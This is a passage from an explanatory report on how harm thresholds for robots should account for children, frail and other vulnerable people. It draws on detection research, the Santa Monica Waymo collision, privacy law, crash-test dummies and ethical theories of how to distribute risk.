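Kenneth Foster, an emeritus professor of bioengineering, told Pappas that such stories would do little to answer the question, and that a health agency would normally review all the evidence systematically. His point is strong because headaches and cancer are common, almost everyone uses a phone, and a person with a headache can't tell what caused it.

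For robots, personal reports are much more useful. If a delivery robot knocks down an elderly man and he breaks his wrist, the cause is clear without a systematic review. Such reports can show a maker which injuries happen and to whom, including people no laboratory would test. The maker can't calculate the rate of injury from them without also counting the harmless contacts.

ICNIRP's standard of proof doesn't transfer well to robots either. Researchers have looked for harm from radio waves below the heating threshold for decades, in very large groups of people, so their failure to find much is informative. But almost nobody has tested how hard a robot can safely hit a frail person. It is also well known that a blow can break a bone, and only the force required is uncertain. A maker who waited for substantiated evidence that 100 N injures care-home residents would be treating a lack of research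 as a sign of safety.

### Radiation without a safe dose

With ionising radiation, everyone agrees on the endpoint, which is cancer, and that high doses cause it. The dispute is over whether small doses cause any. Under the linear no-threshold model, which most regulators use, the risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero:

extra risk = r × dose

A common round figure for r is 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem. A lifetime at the public limit, about 8 rem over 80 years, would therefore add a 0.4% risk of fatal cancer. A worker who received 5 rem every year for 40 years would accumulate 200 rem, which would add a risk of about 10%, although hardly anyone receives close to that much.

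Halving either limit would halve the risk, and only a limit of zero would remove it, so a regulator who accepts the model has to decide how many deaths are acceptable. If doses below some threshold caused no cancer, the regulator could set the limit just under that threshold and leave no risk.

Direct observation can hardly settle the matter. About one American in five dies of cancer. According to the model, a dose of 1 rem would raise that share from 20% to 20.05%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to compare about ten million people who had received the dose with ten million similar people who hadn't. Supporters of the model argue that damage to a single cell can in principle start a cancer. Opponents reply that cells repair most of this damage, and that the model leads regulators to spend money preventing doses that may do no harm.

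In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the model. The commission's July 2026 proposal keeps the annual dose limits and uses an example price of $5,200 for each rem avoided, whether the person's total dose is high or low. A constant price makes sense only if every rem carries about the same risk, so the calculation still seems to rely on the model.

Blows differ from radiation because each person has a threshold for a fracture. A hundred gentle taps don't add up to a broken arm, though repeated presses can add up to a bruise. But thresholds vary so much between people that no useful robot speed is likely to be safe for everyone. A robot maker therefore has to choose an acceptable risk, much as a regulator who accepts the linear model does.

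That risk should depend on the harm. If 10,000 home robots each bump into someone once a month, they cause 120,000 bumps a year. If one bump in 1,000 caused a fracture, 120 bones would be broken each year. At one in 100,000, there would be about one. A maker could set a separate limit for each type of harm and keep the robot within the lowest one. The forces below are invented.

| Endpoint | Share the maker accepts | Limit for healthy workers | Limit for care-home residents |
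|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1 in 2 | 150 N | 170 N |
| Bruise | 1 in 20 | 220 N | 90 N |
| Fracture | 1 in 100,000 | 400 N | 60 N |

Pain gives the lowest limit for the workers, so a maker who tested only for pain would choose the right force for them. But fractures give the lowest limit for the residents, and that maker would allow 170 N, almost three times the force at which their risk of a broken bone becomes unacceptable.

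## Whether a machine can recognise who is vulnerable

Under the invented limits above, a robot could use up to 150 N near a healthy worker but only 60 N near a care-home resident, so it has to determine which of them it is near. In a care home, the robot's location is mostly enough to determine this. On a pavement or in a hospital corridor, the robot has to rely on its sensors or on what somebody has told it.

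### What a sensor can see

| Trait | What a camera can see | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Height, build, sometimes the face | The place and the time of day |
| Use of a wheelchair or walking frame | The device | – |
| Old age | Face, posture and gait | A date of birth on record |
| Osteoporosis (brittle bones) | Nothing reliable | A bone scan, or the person |
| Early pregnancy | Nothing | The person |
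| Use of blood thinners | Nothing | A medical record, or the person |

Even the visible traits are only rough signs of a low threshold for harm. A wheelchair user may be a young athlete with strong bones, and two 80-year-olds may differ more from each other than the average 80-year-old does from the average 50-year-old.

Developers have also done little to train software to recognise the visible traits. Public datasets of street scenes mostly use broad classes such as pedestrians and cyclists, according to *PMMA* (2026). It provides footage from a university car park with nine categories of people using mobility aids. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) describes photographs for training software to tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones. Two people who labelled the same photographs always agreed on whether someone was sitting in the chair,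 but they agreed hardly better than chance on how much of the chair was hidden. Without agreed labels, it is hard to test how well software classifies partly hidden wheelchairs.

Height is the simplest way to recognise a child. A robot with a depth sensor could treat everyone under 150 cm as a child, without looking at faces. It would also slow down for short adults and most people in wheelchairs, but that is safer than mistaking a child for an adult.

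### How often software misses children

Software has to detect a person before it can classify them as a child. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs from four datasets, in which they had labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children.

| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight detectors | 24% | 44% |
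| The two best detectors | 5% | 26–27% |
| Average by day | 19% | 41% |
| Average at night | 38% | 63% |

These were fairly easy cases, because the researchers labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall in the picture and hardly hidden. But the detectors were public research models that worked from single photographs. A robotaxi has newer software, captures many images of each person and usually has laser and radar sensors too, so its miss rate should be far lower. The gap between children and adults is more informative than the miss rate, and earlier research also found it. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that all 24 of the best detectors of the time missed children more often than adults.

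One likely reason is that developers train detectors mostly on adults. Another is that children are smaller. If a 175 cm adult appears 50 pixels tall to a camera 60 metres away, a 110 cm child appears that tall only at 38 metres. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers the 22 metres between those points in two seconds.

Parked cars make this worse. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) found that hiding a pedestrian's lower body hurt detection more than hiding the upper body or head. A bonnet that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a small child.

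Software trained specifically to recognise vulnerable people still misses many of them. Aly and ElAarag (2026), in *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, trained five detectors to find children, elderly people and people with disabilities, and the best missed 26%. They then simulated a pedestrian crossing that gave people three more seconds if the detector spotted a vulnerable person when time was running out. Across 10,000 simulated crossings, the share of people still in the road when the signal changed fell from 9.1% to 2.6%.

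The simulation probably overstates the detector's performance, because it gave the software a separate 74% chance of success in every video frame. The chance of missing someone in ten frames in a row, or a third of a second, would then be about one in 700,000. Real mistakes last longer, because a child half hidden behind a bin in one frame is usually still half hidden in the next.

### Estimating age from a face

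Software can estimate a child's age well from a good photograph. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports tests of commercial algorithms on millions of visa photographs. In the August 2025 update, the best algorithm had an average error of 0.85 years for six-year-olds and 2.2 years for 17-year-olds, while the worst had an average error of 7.3 years for six-year-olds. For people aged 85, one algorithm was wrong by an average of 3.4 years and another by 7.7, enough to put many of them in a younger class.

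Newer entries are even more accurate, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Giving the software an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age also helps. In one of NIST's examples, this cut the average error from 3.0 years to 2.0. But a family that can give its home robot a dated photograph could enter the person's date of birth instead.

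A robot rarely gets an image of a person as good as a visa photograph. NIST (2026) describes visa portraits taken at US consulates in Mexico, with an average of 69 pixels between the eyes. Most of the algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on portraits from immigration offices. Travellers at a border still stop and face the camera, which people near a robot may not do.

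Nowak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, shows that the accuracy of age estimates from faces depends heavily on the software and the position of the camera. A model trained on children aged up to 12 was wrong by 1.9 years on average. Widely used open-source tools were wrong by 19 to 23 years on the same faces because they took children for adults, so a robot using one of them would apply the adult harm limit to a toddler.

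Nowak then ran the system for 17 days on a farm in Zimbabwe where children were present. Camera position affected the results more than model quality did. Even people couldn't verify the age estimates for small, backlit faces. The system couldn't estimate the ages of children under seven from their faces, so robots that work among toddlers would do better to rely on height.

### The collision in Santa Monica

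In January 2026, a vehicle with an automated driving system collided with a student pedestrian, in a crash that shows the limits of machine recognition. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

At about 8:30 am on 23 January, an empty Waymo car was driving away from an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

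The NTSB did not give an impact speed. Waymo put it at under 6 mph (10 km/h), according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If that is right, braking removed about seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy.

The car should brake for anybody, so it didn't need to recognise the girl as a child before braking. Her age mattered earlier, when the software was choosing a speed for the street before any child was in view. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) back.

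A rough calculation suggests that this difference mattered. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square of the speed is only 15² = 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. This holds as long as the real impact speed was no more than 8 mph.

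There were plenty of other signs that a child might appear, and a car can act on all of them without classifying anyone's face. NHTSA (2026), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those conditions, according to ABC News' *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026).

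### When slowing down is worth it

A hypothetical example illustrates the possible benefit of detection. A delivery robot passes 1,000 people, 50 of whom are vulnerable. Its detector misses 5% of the vulnerable people and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| Policy | Too fast near a vulnerable person | Needlessly slow |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary limit | 50 | 0 |
| One worst-case limit | 0 | 950 |
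| Slow only when the detector flags someone | 2.5 | 95 |

Detection looks like the best of the three, but that depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that the person ahead is vulnerable, C the cost of slowing down, and H the harm that slowing avoids, on average, if the person is vulnerable. Slowing is worth it when p × H is greater than C, so the robot should slow when

p > C / H

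Suppose slowing costs 10 cents of working time. Near a vulnerable person, it avoids a one-in-1,000 chance of an injury that the designers value at $20,000, so the expected harm avoided, H, is $20. The robot should slow whenever the probability that the person is vulnerable is above 0.5% (10 cents divided by $20).

Without a detector, each person the robot meets has a 5% chance of being vulnerable, so it should slow for everybody. With the detector, it flags 142.5 of every 1,000 people on average, and a third of them are vulnerable. Of the 857.5 it doesn't flag, 2.5 are vulnerable, or 0.3%, so the robot can pass unflagged people at full speed.

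The detector is useful only if C / H lies between 0.3% and 33%. If slowing avoided $50 of harm instead of $20, the cut-off C / H would be 0.2%, and the robot should slow for everyone, flagged or not, so the detector would make no difference.

A less accurate detector has the same effect. If it missed 26% of vulnerable people, as the best detector in Aly and ElAarag's tests did, 1.5% of the people it didn't flag would be vulnerable, which is three times the cut-off. At these values, using the detector is better than slowing down for everyone only if it misses fewer than about 9% of vulnerable people.

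Invisible conditions can push the miss rate far above that, and a better camera would hardly help. Suppose 25 of the 50 vulnerable people have brittle bones or take blood thinners and look like anyone else. The detector flags only a tenth of them, by accident, so the robot passes about 24 of the 50 too fast instead of 2.5.

The chance that an unflagged person is vulnerable also depends on where the robot is used. If the same robot moved to a care home where 800 of every 1,000 people were vulnerable, 18% of the people it didn't flag would be vulnerable, compared with 0.3% on the street. A maker who tests a detector in a shopping centre therefore can't use the same cut-off score in a care home.

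### Capping the probability of injury

The slowing rule chooses between two speeds. A controller that can choose any force needs a more general rule, which engineers call a chance constraint:

probability that the force exceeds the threshold of the person present ≤ ε

Here ε is the risk of injury that the designers accept in a collision. The controller doesn't know the person's threshold, but it can average over the people who might be there:

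p × V(F) + (1 − p) × O(F) ≤ ε

V(F) is the share of vulnerable people whom a force F would injure, and O(F) is the share of other people it would injure. The controller uses the largest force that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose that the median threshold for a fracture is 200 N for vulnerable people and 600 N for others. Both groups follow log-normal curves with a geometric standard deviation of 1.5, and ε is one in 1,000. (All of these numbers are invented.)

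| What the robot has established | Probability of vulnerability | Permitted force |
|---|---|---|
| The person is certainly not vulnerable | 0% | 171 N |
| The detector hasn't flagged the person | 0.3% | 150 N |
| Nothing | 5% | 87 N |
| The detector has flagged the person | 33% | 66 N |
| The person is certainly vulnerable | 100% | 57 N |

Only one in three people the detector flags is vulnerable, but the permitted force near anyone it flags is close to the lowest value in the table. When a mistake could break a bone, a moderate chance that someone is vulnerable lowers the limit almost as much as certainty would.

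The constraint caps an average, which can hide a large risk to a few people. If the detector misses a frail man and the robot hits him with 150 N, his chance of a fracture is 24% rather than one in 1,000. The average stays low only because the detector misses so few people like him. Designers can add a second constraint, for example that a vulnerable person's risk in a collision must never exceed 5%, whatever the detector reports. That would lower the force from 150 N to 103 N. Like the common limit in the "only tighten" rule, this second constraint still protects people when recognition fails.

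Better recognition also can't make up for a poorly measured injury-risk curve. To keep the risk at one in 1,000 near a flagged person, the controller needs the force that would injure the most fragile 0.3% of vulnerable people. If the geometric standard deviation of the force that injures them were 2 instead of 1.5, the permitted force would fall from 66 N to 30 N. Nobody has measured that spread for fractures in frail people.

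The problem remains even with real data on healthy adults. For pain in the back of the hand, the log-normal and log-logistic curves compared earlier would give limits that differ by a factor of almost three when the risk is capped at one in 100,000. A controller can calculate a limit to three decimal places from either curve, but that precision is no evidence that the limit is accurate.

### Telling the machine

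The surest way for a robot to learn of an invisible condition is for the person to declare it. A resident can enter her own limit in a home robot, and a hospital can give patients wristbands with a small radio tag that signals nearby robots to slow down. In the example, if 15 of the 25 people with invisible conditions wore such a tag, the number the robot passed too fast would fall from about 24 to about 10.

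The tag could transmit only "slow" without containing a diagnosis, so it wouldn't reveal whether the wearer is pregnant, has a bone disease or simply prefers robots to move slowly.

People forget tags, though, and batteries run out. A robot that treats everyone without a tag as robust would go too fast around those who need protection most, such as a confused patient who has taken off her wristband. Where the operator controls access, it is safer to give trained staff a tag that allows the faster limit and have the robot move slowly near anyone without one. A flat battery then slows the robot instead of risking an injury. A visitor may walk beside a tagged worker, so the robot should speed up only if everyone in range has a tag. Even then, a worker could lend his tag to someone else.

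Some signals indicate that a group of vulnerable people may be nearby. A stopped school bus means that children may be crossing, and the bus is easier for a car to recognise than a child behind it. But the software also has to respond correctly. In November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

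When the evidence is poor, the robot should keep to the slower limit, as the home robot with the blocked camera did. If its camera can identify a child only within three metres, the robot must already be moving slowly enough at that distance to reach the speed limit for children before contact. Where slowing or stopping is dangerous, as when a robot is lifting a patient, the designers need to choose another safe state in advance.

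### What privacy law allows

A robot that looks for frailty collects medical information about strangers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this prohibition also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. A company whose robot infers a bone or nerve disease from the way someone walks would therefore probably need an exception, and a delivery robot can't ask every passer-by for consent.

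Age is easier because it isn't health data, and the GDPR's special protection for biometric data applies only when a company uses them to identify someone. A robot that measures a child's height, chooses a speed and deletes the picture poses fairly little legal risk, although the ordinary rules on personal data may still apply. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that estimating age from a face doesn't require a stored photograph either. But the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk some systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics, which could include age or disability. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry.

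The Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to require current employees to answer questions about a disability or take a medical examination only if this is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer who wanted to use bone scans to set a robot's limits for each worker would have to show that a slower robot or a fence wouldn't be enough.

Even a lawful system can reveal private information through the robot's behaviour. If a factory robot slows down only beside one worker, her colleagues may guess that she is pregnant before she has told anyone. False alarms make such guesses somewhat less reliable. In the street example, two of every three people the robot slowed for weren't vulnerable.

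Deleting pictures protects privacy but destroys evidence. The NTSB used video from the car and a school security camera to work out how the girl in Santa Monica crossed the road. A maker could compromise by overwriting recordings after a few minutes unless the robot touches someone.

Privacy protections also limit how well anyone can test these systems. Every face found in the wheelchair photographs was blurred, and 116 pictures were left out because they showed children, so the test can't measure how well the software recognises a child in a wheelchair.

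## What stricter limits cost, and who bears the remaining risk

Even a robot that recognised every frail person would have to slow down near them, and its owner would bear the cost of the lost time. If it kept its speed, more frail people would be injured. Slowing down can also hurt people who need the robot's help if it reaches them too late.

### Lost output in factories

A robot loses most of its speed when its designers don't know what it might hit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* calculates the speeds that ISO's contact limits allow for a Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm, averaged over many positions and directions of impact. The first column gives the speeds allowed when three things are known: which body part the arm might hit, that this part can recoil, and how heavy the arm effectively is at that moment. Each later column gives the speeds when one more of these is unknown.

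| Body part | Everything known | Fixed estimate of the arm's mass | Part may be trapped | Any contact may be with the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 2.21 m/s | 1.99 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Upper arm | 1.68 m/s | 1.24 m/s | 0.37 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 0.88 m/s | 0.42 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

When a factory doesn't know how a robot might hit someone and assumes the worst case, the permitted speed for contact with a hand falls by a factor of 22. Protecting more sensitive people reduces speed much less. In the earlier example, moving the limit from the 75th percentile to the 5th divided the speed by about three. A factory that wants a stricter limit can recover much of the lost speed by keeping the arm below head height and away from surfaces that could trap a hand. Many small firms accept the worst-case speed anyway, because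 it is simpler and cheaper than a system that tracks people.

These are calculations, and measured losses are harder to find. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, researchers covered a larger arm, a UR10e, with eleven pressure-sensing pads and had it imitate a pick-and-place job at 50 cm/s. It hit a person's hand once in every run. With every pad at its most sensitive, the robot stopped at every touch, and a run took 9.96 seconds on average. When software adjusted the pads' sensitivity 25 times a second, according to how hard each part of the arm could hit at that moment, the robot ignored harmless touches and a run took 7.28 seconds. When the robot backed away from touches instead of stopping, the same adjustment cut the time from 9.98 to 5.97 seconds.

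Those savings of 27% and 40% depend almost entirely on the assumption that a run takes five seconds longer whenever the robot reacts. The researchers added this time because somebody in a real factory often has to restart the robot. The robot reacted to all of the touches under the strict setting and to about 35% under the adaptive one. Without the added seconds, a run took about 4.9 or 5.0 seconds under either setting. A sensitive robot therefore loses much time only where people bump into it often. If a robot touched someone once in 1,000 runs, the adaptive setting would save about three seconds in 83 minutes of work.

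The same experiments suggest that some of the speed reduction makes nobody safer. In the four situations where the team compared ISO's formula with measurements, the formula predicted forces of 276 to 293 N, while the instrument measured 74 to 125 N. In those situations, a robot held to the formula would therefore move at less than half the speed a measurement would justify.

Padding also lets a robot move faster under the same force limit. Petr Svarny and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins*, measured 2,250 collisions and found that a soft cover cut the force of brief blows by about 40%. That reduction allows about two thirds more speed. The owner pays for the cover once, and the workers keep the same protection.

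### When help comes late or not at all

A limit can also make a robot so slow that people stop using it and do the work by hand. The best measurements of the harm this causes come from studies of simpler machines. In *An evaluation of a "best practices" musculoskeletal injury prevention program in nursing homes*, James Collins and colleagues (2004) followed 1,728 nursing staff at six American homes before and after the homes bought mechanical lifts, trained staff to use them and banned lifting residents by hand. Compensation claims for injuries from moving residents fell by about 61%. The programme cost $158,556 and paid for itself in under three years.

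There was no comparison group, and the training and the ban probably helped as well as the lifts. But if a safety rule had kept the lifts out, many of those back injuries would still have happened, and nobody would have recorded the rule as a cause. Speed matters because nursing staff often don't use a lift when it takes too long. A lifting robot that moves at a tenth of its normal speed may be very gentle with residents but go unused.

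Frail people also get hurt when they act without help. Eileen Hitcho and colleagues (2004), in *Characteristics and circumstances of falls in a hospital setting*, studied 183 falls at an American hospital. Nobody was assisting the patient in 79% of them, and half were related to going to the toilet. If a stricter limit means a robot takes 40 seconds instead of 20 to bring a walking frame, some patients might set off without it. Nobody seems to have measured how many would.

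Insulin pumps are the clearest case because researchers have measured what frail patients lose without them. In the dialysis trial described earlier, automation kept patients' glucose in the target range for about three and a half hours more each day. A maker that withheld its pump from such patients because they are frail would have fewer accidents to report, but the patients would be worse off.

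### The people missing from crash tests

Car safety shows how the remaining risk can fall on one group without anyone deciding that it should. American regulators have used crash dummies since the 1970s. They began with a dummy of a midsize man, then scaled it down to represent a small woman and up to represent a large man. Campaigners have asked for an accurate female dummy since at least 1980, according to Michigan Public (2025). Svensson points out that official and consumer tests still use the average man to represent the average adult.

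Women are more likely than men to die in comparable crashes, but the difference has shrunk. The first two figures below are for people in the front seats and come from NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). The third comes from NHTSA's announcement of a related study.

| Model years of the vehicles | Women's extra risk of death |
|---|---|
| 1960–2009 | 18.3% |
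| 2010–2020 | 6.3% |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% |

Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, found a larger gap of about 12% among 25-year-olds in passenger cars. They counted crashes between 2010 and 2020, many involving older cars, whereas NHTSA counted cars built in those years. That probably explains part of the difference. A woman who drives a 15-year-old car benefits little from the smaller gap in new ones.

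Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based differences in odds of motor vehicle crash injury outcomes*, found that women had higher odds than men of most kinds of moderate injury in frontal crashes, and the estimates were higher for leg injuries in particular. For most serious injuries, and for most injuries in side and rear crashes, the differences were not statistically significant. Serious injuries are rarer, so a real difference could have gone undetected. The 73% figure often quoted in news reports comes from a 2019 study led by the University of Virginia and refers to women's higher odds of serious injury when wearing seat belts in frontal crashes.

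Some of the gap in injury risk between women and men comes from what they drive and how they crash. *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared drivers before and after accounting for these differences. The institute reported in 2021 that women were three times as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury in a frontal crash and twice as likely to suffer a serious one. In comparable crashes, women were still twice as likely to suffer a moderate injury but only slightly more likely to suffer a serious one. More than 20% of the men had crashed in pickup trucks, compared with less than 5% of the women, and men were more often driving the vehicle that struck the other.

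This kind of explanation doesn't remove the unfairness. If a woman in a small car breaks her leg because a heavy pickup hit her, the pickup's weight protected its driver partly by shifting harm onto her.

Age affects the risk of death in comparable crashes far more than sex does. In a 2013 analysis for NHTSA, Charles Kahane estimated that this risk rises by about 3% with each year of age, so a 75-year-old has more than three times the risk of a 35-year-old. The 6.3% gap between women and men equals about two years of ageing. Yet the official American crash tests don't use a dummy built to represent an older person. NHTSA is collecting data from the donated bodies of older women, including some with poor bone quality, mainly to improve computer models of the body and estimates of injury risk.

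### A new female dummy

In November 2025 the US government released the design of THOR-05F, a crash-test dummy that represents a small woman (5th percentile in size). Engineers based its shape and movement on women's bodies rather than on a scaled-down man's. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely the dummy's movement matches a human body's, with lower scores meaning a closer match. THOR-05F averaged 1.21, compared with 2.66 for the older small female dummy. The chest improved most, from 4.25 to 1.50.

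An early version of the dummy had ribs that bent in a severe test, so engineers redesigned the chest. The new chest withstood the same test, and in 570 further tests the readings varied by less than 10% from one dummy or laboratory to another.

Regulators can't yet use the dummy to judge whether a car is safe enough. NHTSA still has to finish the seating instructions, tests in a range of cars, and the injury criteria, which convert a reading such as chest compression into a probability of injury. It also has to issue a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gave 2027 or 2028 as the earliest date for using the dummy in new-car tests. In August 2026 the agency proposed delaying its updated crashworthiness ratings by two years, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), which could also delay the dummy's use. The She DRIVES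 Act, a bill before the Senate, would require the most advanced devices available.

Not everyone thinks the change is urgent. A spokesman for IIHS told Fortune (2025) that its researchers were confident the current dummies were "doing a good job". Carmakers have narrowed the gap in deaths using those dummies and better seat belts and airbags, which supports his view. But a gap in leg injuries remains, which supports the campaigners, and THOR-05F's lower legs move much more like a woman's than the current dummy's do. Still, one small dummy can't represent the average woman, let alone an old one, and a carmaker that designs for a few test bodies may still overlook people whose bodies fall between them.

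### Protecting people by keeping them out

The cheapest way to protect vulnerable people from a robot is to keep them away from it. The robot can then run at full speed, and recorded injuries fall.

Johnson Controls, the American battery maker, took this approach with lead. At first it warned women about the risk to a fetus and let them decide. Then eight employees became pregnant while their blood lead was above the level OSHA considered critical for people planning a family. In 1982 the company barred women from jobs with lead exposure unless they had medical proof that they couldn't have children. One woman had herself sterilised to keep her job. A 50-year-old divorced woman lost pay when the company moved her to another job. The company also refused leave to a man who wanted to lower his blood lead before becoming a father.

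In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), all nine Supreme Court justices ruled against a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead. The majority noted that the policy applied only to women, despite evidence that lead also harms men's fertility. It held that an employer may exclude one sex only if sex affects the ability to do the job, and fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else. The majority left decisions about future children to the parents and held that the extra cost of employing women was no defence. Three justices thought a similar policy could be lawful if a company proved that lawsuits over injured children would be ruinous.

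Admitting only robust workers to a robot line would raise the same problem. An employer that kept the proposed upper-arm limit of 110 N and hired only people who felt no pain at that force would turn away about half of the men and nine in ten of the women. The rule wouldn't mention sex, but under American law the employer would still have to justify a test with such unequal results.

Workers with a medical condition have weaker protection against exclusion from jobs. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed an employer to reject a man with liver disease because refinery chemicals might endanger his own health. An employer must still assess the individual and can't rely on a general belief about people with the condition. So a factory probably couldn't bar all women over 60 from a robot line, but it might lawfully bar one woman with severe osteoporosis if no reasonable adjustment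 would make the job safe.

Excluding vulnerable workers from jobs near robots is fairer when the employer pays for it. OSHA's lead standard requires companies to move workers whose blood lead is too high away from lead exposure, and to maintain their pay and seniority for up to 18 months. A company that had to do the same for anyone too easily injured to work near its robot would have a reason to buy a softer one. Without such a rule, the excluded worker bears the cost in lost wages, which the robot's safety record doesn't include.

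The same thing can happen on a pavement without any policy. If older people stay at home because delivery robots frighten them, collisions will fall and the robots will look safer than they are.

### Three ways to share out the risk

Ethical disagreements about harm limits are usually about how to weigh one person's risk against another's. In an invented example, a care home has 100 residents and a robot that fetches things for them. Ten residents have brittle bones but walk steadily. The other 90 have sound bones but poor balance, and if the robot is slow, some of them get up to fetch things themselves and fall. The table gives each resident's yearly chance of a fracture.

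| Robot's speed | Brittle-boned residents, from the robot | Others, from the robot | Others, from falls while fetching | Expected fractures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm/s | 9% | 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| 30 cm/s | 4% | 1% | 2% | 3.1 |
| 15 cm/s | 1% | 1% | 6% | 6.4 |

At every speed, 1% of residents break a bone by tripping over the robot.

Someone who wants the least total harm, and who considers a broken hip equally bad whoever suffers it, would choose 60 cm/s. Across 100 such homes, this speed would prevent 40 fractures a year compared with 30 cm/s. The economist John Harsanyi gave the most persuasive defence of this view, which asks what speed you would choose if you didn't know which resident you would be. Your chance of a fracture would be 2.7% at 60 cm/s and 3.1% at 30 cm/s, so you would choose 60 cm/s out of self-interest. But if a fracture is more than 1.8 times as bad for a brittle-boned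 resident as for the others, perhaps because she may never walk again, 30 cm/s does less total harm.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. At 60 cm/s, a brittle-boned woman can object that she faces a 9% risk so that others can avoid a much smaller one. Slowing to 30 cm/s would cut her risk by five percentage points and raise each of the others' by only one, so no other resident has as strong an objection. Slowing again to 15 cm/s would cut her risk by three more points but raise each of the others' by four, so they would then have the stronger objection. On this view, the limit should therefore be 30 cm/s.

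The weakness of this view is that it gives little weight to how many people are harmed. With one brittle-boned woman and 10,000 other residents, it would allow about 100 extra fractures a year to reduce her risk by five percentage points. Some philosophers therefore let many smaller complaints outweigh a larger one when the harms are similar in kind, which means adding up harms across people in some cases.

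A supporter of equal risk chooses 15 cm/s, the only speed at which the robot endangers everyone equally. On this view, the care home brought in the robot, and every resident has the same claim not to be endangered by it. At any higher speed, the brittle-boned residents bear extra risk for other people's convenience. But at 15 cm/s, the other 90 residents face a 7% risk of a fracture, up from 3% at the middle speed. If the supporter counted fractures from every cause, 30 cm/s would come closest to equal risk, with 4% for one group and 3% for the other.

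So the choice between the two lower speeds depends on whether the operator is responsible for harm that its caution causes. A care home owes its residents help as well as protection from its machines, so it should count the falls that caution causes. A delivery company owes a passer-by no help, and she gains nothing from its robot, so she has a much stronger claim that the robot itself should be no more dangerous to her than to anyone else.

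A separate limit for each group could avoid much of this conflict. If the robot slowed to 15 cm/s near the ten brittle-boned residents and served the others at 60 cm/s without delay, the risk would be 1% for the brittle-boned residents and 2% for the others. The home would expect 1.9 fractures a year, and all three views would prefer this to any single speed. If the robot failed to recognise a brittle-boned resident one time in five, that group's risk would rise to 2.6% and the total to about 2.1 fractures. This would still be fewer than at any single speed, but a supporter of equal risk could fairly object that the robot was again most dangerous to the people with the weakest bones.
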